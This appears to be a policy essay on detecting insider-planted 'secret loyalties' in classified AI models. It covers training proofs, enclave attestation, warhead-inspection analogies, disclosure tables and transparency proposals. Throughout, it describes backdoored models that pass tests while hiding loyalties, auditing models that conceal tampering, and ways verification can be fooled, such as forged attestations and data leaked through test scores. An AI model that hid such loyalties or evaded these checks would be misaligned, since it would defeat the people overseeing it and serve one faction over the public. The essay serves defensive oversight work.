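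Legitimate changes also alter the hash. For example, developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which gives the file a completely different hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave does the conversion itself and signs a record linking the old hash to the new one.

A similar record could help the engineer who discovered the overnight retraining. It would list hashes of the old weights, each data file, the training code and the new weights. If Dr. Chen's team kept hashes of the files it supplied, anyone comparing the two lists would see that one file came from somewhere else. They could do this without clearance to read the file, although someone would then have to read it.

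### Proving how a model was trained

A record like that depends on trusting the hardware that signs it. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a round of training was done as claimed, the developer first publishes commitments to the starting weights, the data and the final weights. A commitment works like a hash, but also lets the developer prove facts about the hidden contents. The developer then writes the training calculations as equations and answers random mathematical challenges about them, which someone who had cheated would almost certainly fail.

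A valid proof shows that this data, used in the declared way, turned the first set of weights into the second. If the final weights also match the deployed model, nobody can have added another round of training. The overnight retraining would be detectable because the deployed weights would no longer match the ones in the proof. ALPINE's head could still add his file, but he couldn't leave it out of the data that reviewers ask to see. The proof wouldn't show whether the file was harmless.

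Proving how a model was trained takes far longer than training it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that can prove a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, each step takes two to four minutes to prove, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take up to about 70 hours on one chip. At the same ratio, proving three months of pretraining would take about 250 years on the hardware that did the training. Proofs may become practical first for post-training, because it is shorter. Reviewers also need them most there, because post-training gives an insider the greatest advantage.

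Proofs about a model's answers are more developed. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's system that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, but the system proves only which model produced an answer.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well the finished model does on a test, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't adjust the model after seeing the test material. The auditor then chooses the material, and the developer proves the score. For a model of 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Because the proof covers only the test score, a secretly loyal model with the right score would pass.

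A secret programme has a simpler option, because its reviewers can work on site. They could take the saved weights from before the overnight retraining, repeat the training with the declared data and compare the results. This would take about one night of computing. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can prevent an exact match, though Xia and colleagues cite methods for removing them.

For a long pretraining run, reviewers could repeat a random sample of steps, as long as the programme had saved the weights often enough. If a tamperer had altered 1% of the steps, repeating a random sample of 200 steps would catch at least one altered step 87% of the time. But a tamperer who needed to alter only a few steps would probably go undetected.

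### How inspectors could check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but the measurements that would convince them could also reveal its design. The traditional solution is an information barrier, an instrument that keeps the measurements hidden and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The host country worries that the instrument might leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it.

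In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the instrument should never record the secret. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a reference warhead known to be genuine, then through the one they wanted to check. Each time, a grid of detectors would count the neutrons that came out. On their own, these counts would reveal the design, so the host would secretly load both grids with the same random starting numbers.

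In a simplified version, each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0. Suppose two matching detectors both start at 5. The genuine warhead adds 4, for a total of 9, so its detector shows 1. If the second warhead is the same, its detector also shows 1. The inspectors see both displays but not the starting number, so any count from 0 to 7 could have produced the 1, and they learn nothing about the design. If someone has removed material and the second warhead adds 6 instead, its detector shows 3, and the mismatch reveals the fraud. In computer simulations, the full method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

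The inspectors also need to know that the host loaded both grids with the same numbers. Glaser and colleagues illustrate the solution with buckets of marbles. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs to open, checks that they match, and then uses the tenth. A host who had rigged one pair would have a one-in-ten chance of it being used in the real test. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) later demonstrated key parts of the method in an experiment.

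Reviewers of AI models could borrow random selection from warhead inspection. The programme could prepare several identical machines, and the reviewers could pick some at random to take apart and use one of the others. A rival method checks a warhead against a list of agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Its weakness is that a host who knows the list also knows which frauds will pass. Reviewers should expect the same problem when a developer knows a safety test in advance.

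Two copies of an AI model are easy to compare because a hash can do it, without the neutron measurements used for warheads. It is harder to find a reference copy known to be genuine. The 2016 paper suggests letting inspectors choose a warhead from missiles in service. A country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes, so that warhead is probably genuine. The same reasoning doesn't work for AI models, because a tamperer wants the altered model in service. Choosing a deployed model at random proves that the government uses it, but not that it is free of changes made to serve someone else.

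*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas no examination of an AI model's workings yet gives evidence that all experts would accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more hopeful, and concludes that good preparation could make the foreseeable problems of checking AI treaties no worse than those arms control has handled. But Baker focuses on agreements about large-scale AI development and the chips it uses, and measuring how someone used a chip is easier than determining whom a model favours.

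### What if an inspector is a spy?

A foreign service could recruit an inspector as it would any other member of staff. The export limit would stop her from taking the weights, and read-only access would stop her from altering the model. She could still memorise the training recipe, or report a clean result when she had found a problem. A second, independent reviewer would help guard against a false report but would be one more person who had seen the recipe.

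Double-blind tests remove most of this risk, since the tester never sees the recipe. But she writes the scoring code and could design it to read the weights and hide information about them in the score. A ten-digit score can carry about 33 bits. The programme could limit this leak by rounding scores to whole percentages and restricting the number of tests.

On-site reviewers can't do their job without learning secrets. As in the toy calculation, it seems better to give a few of them full access and accept a small risk that the know-how leaks than to split the data and the code between separate teams.

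### What if the suspect owns the hardware?

Secure enclaves were designed for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. Asad and colleagues explain that the customer must still trust whoever physically holds the machine not to attack the chip. In a secret programme, the person holding the machine may be the one suspected of tampering.

Such attacks are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, an attacker fits a small device between a computer's memory and its socket and extracts secrets from the enclave. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers have also extracted the root secret from an early generation of AMD chips, which let them forge attestations. A director who could do this could produce a valid signature for a test that never took place.

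*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, and proposes a way to confirm that it is in a trusted provider's data centre. That would help a company's customers, but not reviewers who already know that the machine is in the director's building. Trask and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner don't work together, but a government may be able to pressure the manufacturer.

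Reviewers could supply the test machine themselves, seal it and keep it under joint guard between visits. The programme would want to inspect it for hidden transmitters, and both sides could choose it at random from a larger batch, as with the buckets. The machine would never leave once it had held the weights.

They could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers, so a forger would have to defeat all of them. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one chip would expose the weights. A programme inside an SL5 facility can take that risk more safely than a cloud customer can, because a thief who broke the chip would still have to get the weights out of the building.

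### What if the review tools are compromised?

Reviewers who have to read 300,000 example answers will want help from an AI model. If the programme built that model, it may have the same loyalty they are looking for. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which one altered coding model plants weaknesses in software across the economy, and a model that writes auditing software could do similar damage on a smaller scale. Thiergart and colleagues treat a compromised AI model as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically against it.

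An outside model would be safer. Bringing one in doesn't break the rule against exports, but the programme would have to screen it, and it could never leave after reading classified data. The reviewers should choose the model themselves and record its hash before the programme knows which one they will use. Two models from unrelated developers would be safer still, because a tamperer would have to corrupt both.

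Reviewers can also test their tools by hiding known examples of tampering in the data. If a tool finds 45 out of 50, they have some idea of how much it misses. But if the tool is itself a model loyal to one minister, it might flag everything except material that helps that minister. So the planted examples need to favour many people, including whoever would gain most from a clean report. The reviewers should also read some of the unflagged answers themselves.

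## Which facts about a secret model can be shared widely?

On-site inspection depends on a few people who visit occasionally. The analysts who use a model every day, the engineers who maintain it and the legislators who fund it are far more numerous, and some of them might notice tampering without examining the weights. To do that, they need facts such as how the model is supposed to behave and who may order changes to it.

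Some leaks do more harm than others, which the earlier toy calculation ignored. A leak of the training recipe would be serious, but a rule about how the model should summarise complaints would, on its own, give a foreign intelligence service almost nothing. Secrecy therefore conflicts with oversight much less for some facts than for others.

### Sorting the facts

No published work seems to rank facts about a model by both their value to a thief and their value for detecting tampering. The rankings below are inferences from the evidence on theft and auditing.

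| Fact | Help in noticing tampering | Help to a thief | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification of the model's behaviour | Moderate | Little | The public, minus some military details |
| Who may retrain or command the model | High | Little for job titles, more for names | All staff for job titles, overseers for names |
| Compute use | Low for totals, high for a list of runs | Little for totals, some for a list | The public for totals, overseers for the list |
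| Capability results | Low | Little | The public, minus details of dangerous abilities |
| Training data | High | High | On-site reviewers |
| Training code | High | High | On-site reviewers |
| Algorithmic insights | Low | Very high | People who need them for their work |
| Weights | High, with the right tools | Very high | On-site reviewers |

The list of people who may retrain the model would have helped the engineer who discovered the overnight retraining. If she had known that two particular offices had to approve any retraining, she could have asked whether both had signed, without asking what the retraining was for. The list needs only job titles for this. Names would show a foreign service whom to recruit, so only overseers should have them.

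Compute totals are safe to publish but too coarse to reveal a small change to a model. Suppose a programme runs 10,000 chips for three months, and someone uses 100 of them for eight hours to retrain a model. That would be about 0.004% of the quarter's computing. A list of every training run, with its date and the office that approved it, would show the extra run. But a rival could use the same list to work out what the programme is experimenting with, so it should go to overseers rather than the public.

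Capability results reveal little about a secret loyalty, because a secretly loyal model can do as well on tests as an honest one. But if legislators know that a model can do the work of a hundred AI researchers, they also know that its director may no longer need human accomplices, and they can demand closer inspection. The results do give rivals a few clues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from published test scores, or from its answers and how quickly it produces them.

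The training data and code contain the best evidence of what ALPINE's head did, but they are also worth stealing. A programme could still give a wider group the list of file hashes described earlier, so that Dr. Chen could spot the extra file herself.

Algorithmic insights are the clearest case for secrecy. A reviewer would learn almost nothing about whom the model favours from knowing why a training recipe is efficient, while a rival could use that knowledge in every model it trains. But the training code is full of such insights, so anyone who reads it for signs of tampering will learn some of them. Methods for planting and detecting loyalties are an exception. Forethought wants developers to share detection research with auditors, who would otherwise be using weaker methods than the people they are checking.

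Reviewers also need to keep the details of their next test secret from the programme, because an insider who knew them could prepare the model to pass.

### What would a published specification catch?

A model specification describes how a model should behave, and developers train the model to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. Suppose FrontierOrg's specification required the model to treat all complaints the same way, whoever they were about. An analyst who noticed that the model made complaints about one minister sound unusually mild could point to this rule. Without it, her supervisor could reply that the model was meant to work that way, and she would have no grounds to disagree.

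An analyst would still need enough examples to detect tampering. Suppose the model normally marks 90% of complaints as serious but marks only 12 of the 20 that concern the minister. If it treated all complaints alike, a result that low would occur by chance about once in 2,400 samples. The complaints about the minister might be less serious, but she could check by changing the name and running the model again. Strict need-to-know rules could keep her from noticing the pattern at all, because each analyst might see only one or two of the 20 complaints.

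Publishing a model's specification works best against favouritism that somebody has put in writing. Forethought imagines a government that trains military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. A legislator who read the specification could notice the gap before the robots entered service. Publication would also have revealed that the US military was interested in a model that rarely refuses requests, a fact the public learned only through a lawsuit.

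But a specification can't reveal a loyalty that nobody wrote down, and ALPINE's head would be unlikely to mention his phrase in a public document. Forethought warns that a developer could train a model to appear to follow its specification while hiding a loyalty. High compliance scores would then be misleading, and an official could cite them as proof that the model was honest.

Vague rules could also be dangerous if the model is trained to resolve ambiguity by working out what their author meant. Forethought objects that this gives the author too much power, because they may have had intentions that no other reader could detect. For example, a rule that the model should "protect the stability of the government" might sound harmless to the public but mean something different to the minister who drafted it.

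The programme would probably withhold part of a classified model's specification, because an enemy who knew exactly when a military drone would hold its fire could exploit the rule. But the withheld part is also the safest place for an official to write an instruction that favours them. The programme could publish a hash of the full text, so that overseers with complete copies could confirm that they all had the same document. They would still need to check that the programme trained the model on that document.

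### Forethought's disclosure list

Forethought recommends that AI projects share five kinds of information:

- what their models can do, including models that they use only internally
- who uses the models, for what purpose and with how much compute
- the specifications, and how well the models follow them
- the project's safeguards against people using AI to seize power
- the project's own assessment of that risk

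Ideally all of this would be public. Where publication would endanger national security, help people misuse the models or expose trade secrets, Forethought wants the project to give the full version to several trusted groups. These include a significant number of the project's employees, officials in the executive, legislators (with several from each major party), and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The project would publish redacted versions for everyone else, and share more with academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists where it could.

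Sharing these facts with all the major parties would make it harder for a governing majority to ignore a model that favoured its own leader. Sharing them with many employees would help expose false statements about the model, because the people best able to recognise such statements often work on it. For example, a tester who reads that the programme retrained the model four times this year may remember five retrainings.

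Redactions can hide embarrassing facts as easily as dangerous ones. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to have enough access to check that the shared information is accurate and that each redaction is justified. A legislator with no technical training could then rely on the auditors' judgement. In a classified programme, an evaluator answering to Congress would be well suited to do this work on site, under the kind of secure inspection described earlier.

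Forethought does not estimate how much its list would help foreign spies. Most of the information falls in the low-risk rows of the table, but details of who uses a model and for what could expose a military operation. The list also works only if leaders keep honouring it. In its 2024 note on a single Western project, Forethought points out that such a project could abandon its checks and balances more easily than it could escape competition, because the checks would only be a matter of policy.

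### The case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a broader argument in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it. He predicted that the developer of the first AGI would try to keep it secret for longer, while using it to build more powerful systems.

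In that situation, Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the systems can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would have to settle questions such as whether a model should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. He compares them to the physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists calculated that the test was safe, but he thinks an AGI project would have less to calculate and would rely more on speculation.

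Kokotajlo worries mainly that such a group would mistakenly trust an AI system that had goals its makers never intended. But he also thinks the group could instruct the system to help it take over the government. He expects project leaders to tell the president early, partly to protect themselves. A president who already supported the project, and had heard that secrecy was vital against China, would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor. That would discourage the engineer, whose complaint might eventually reach the same president.

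He had opposed openness because he feared that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would probably find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

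The precedent supports only part of his argument. It suggests that a government gains little by hiding a project's existence from its own legislature when a capable enemy already knows about it. But the most valuable material Soviet spies obtained was the bomb's design, and publishing the design would have given it to every other country too. By the same reasoning, the case for telling legislators what an AI model can do is stronger than the case for publishing its training recipe.

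Kokotajlo wants companies to promise not to train AGI in secret and to publish the test scores of their best internal models. They would also publish a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to use, and let employees criticise it publicly without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers could query every model a company still used internally, while the company monitored their queries. He doesn't propose releasing the weights. He admits that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in these policies than in the argument behind them.

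Ten thousand researchers could test a model extensively even with black-box access. If they split up the 200,000 conversations in the earlier search for a loyalty to any of 100 politicians, each would have only 20 to run. They might still miss a loyalty that appeared only in classified work, and a government couldn't let 10,000 outsiders question a model trained on classified reports. The proposal therefore suits a company's frontier model better than the version on a military network.

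### Publishing nearly everything

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, goes much further and recommends a plan it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and regulate it together, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency".

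Under this second principle, the public could see almost everything AI researchers can see, including training code and the designs of new models. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on a partly trained model. The weights would stay inside the data centres, and not even researchers could view them directly. The data centres would also protect customers' information and much of the training data.

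The plan would limit outgoing data from the research centres to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it into a public record. The limit alone would not protect the weights, because a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to send, or less than six hours if a thief had compressed it a hundredfold. But the thief would also have to get past the controls on the weights, and the transfer would have to go unnoticed in the public record.

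Total research transparency would seriously hinder someone like ALPINE's head. Thousands of strangers could see the line of code that loaded his extra file, and both governments would keep records of every training run. But he might still be able to put the file among the training data that the plan keeps private. Outsiders would then see that the file existed but couldn't read it. If the rules let them leave it out, they could train a copy of the model without it and compare the two.

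One argument for going this far is that it is hard to decide in advance what to disclose. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, describes preparing a report on the risk that companies could lose control of their AI. The researchers had to justify each question by its connection to that risk, so they couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

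Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many points the group had missed. This is one participant's account, and it concerns companies rather than a government, but a classified programme would probably impose tighter limits on questions and discussion.

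Planned Obsolescence argues that total transparency would make it much harder for a company to plant secret loyalties in systems that governments and armed forces depend on. But it accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It presents a more limited system based on outside auditors as the realistic outcome.

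### What if rivals use what they read?

The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to rivals under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a guarded site and auditors released redacted reports, it guesses that 47% would still leak, mainly because researchers would carry ideas out in their heads. If neither researchers nor auditors could leave the site or send messages, it guesses 14%. The project says its members are not security experts and invites specialists to improve these estimates.

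Plan A tries to limit the damage by controlling chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would trace existing chips through manufacturers' records, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. They would then move the chips into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could check the monitoring equipment. That equipment does not exist yet and might take a year or two to develop.

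A hidden project would have only the chips that escaped the deal. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal, and puts its chance of secretly building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 at around 10%. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a 30-fold shortage equals about three years of algorithmic progress, so a hidden project that could read every published method would still be well behind.

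That protection lasts only as long as the deal. The same estimates give about a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or become much weaker before 2040. The countries could then take back their chips but not the research they had published. A commenter on *AI 2040* objects to the plan for this reason, arguing that governments should prefer policies they can reverse. Another worries that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous, and nobody can recall those models either.

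An extract from the scenario *AI 2040* describes a difficult case, in which researchers find a promising way to let models keep learning while people use them. The method would be valuable to the economy, but it would also be "a huge gift" to any hidden projects and would undermine safety checks done before a model's release. Companies and non-profits around the world publicly discuss what to do about it. Public debate may produce a better decision, but the hidden projects have already heard about the idea by the time it starts.

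The plan aims to use regulation to steer companies towards advances that are harder to copy, such as large collections of training tasks. It also predicts that companies will spend less on risky research if competitors can immediately see the results. One commenter thinks the plan exaggerates this effect, since a company could still profit from being first.

### Facts and priorities

Those who want to guard algorithmic insights think openness would give away too much. In *Lock Down the Labs* (Situational Awareness, 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argues that laboratories are already developing the key algorithmic secrets and must protect them from foreign states now. The proposed *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the NSA write a guide to defending AI from theft, which the bill defines to cover "core algorithmic insights"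 as well as weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the most detailed case for this side, although they call the wider question of sharing insights highly contested. They point out that methods for improving a finished model are often cheap. A small team could apply one to a model that anyone can download, so chip controls would do little to stop them. Some of these methods might help people without expertise develop weapons.

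The two sides disagree about several matters of fact. Kokotajlo assumes that China will learn most of what matters by spying, in which case secrecy mainly keeps Americans uninformed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting insights is hard but "not intractable". The known cases of spying don't settle the question, because they show that thieves can obtain secrets but not how many they fail to obtain. The sides also need to know how much a stolen method is worth to a country with fewer chips. Researchers could study this by giving teams the same published method and different amounts of computing power.

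Other disagreements are about which outcomes are worse, and better evidence about leaks wouldn't settle them. The AI Futures Project says the choice depends on whether a government worries more about hidden projects or about poor regulation, and the Project itself worries more about poor regulation. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide military competition between states, so he thinks a lost lead could be irreversible.

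A third approach would keep research secret but let more governments see it. In a discussion of the plan reported with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter suggests limiting advanced research to people with security clearances and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replies that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant notes that if both governments learned a very efficient method, each could secretly use it. If an insider had given a model a secret loyalty to use against domestic rivals, foreign observers would at least be outside that insider's chain of command, but they might prefer to exploit the loyalty rather than report it.

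Guarding against spies and guarding against insider tampering both call for keeping the weights locked up, and neither requires hiding the model's specification or the list of offices that may order retraining. The two goals conflict mostly over training code and algorithmic insights. When the aim is to detect tampering, a government could avoid much of this conflict by letting a few reviewers read the code on site, since the public doesn't need to know how the model was trained to know whether it follows its rules. Kokotajlo's wider aim of having thousands of scientists look for unintended dangers would require much more openness.

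Delayed publication could also reduce the conflict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights are valuable for only a few weeks, while others may be valuable for years. A programme could publish a hash of its training code immediately and the code itself once its methods were out of date. An insider who added a suspicious line would know that outsiders might eventually read it. But if the methods stayed valuable for three years, a minister who wanted the line added could win an election before any outsider saw it.
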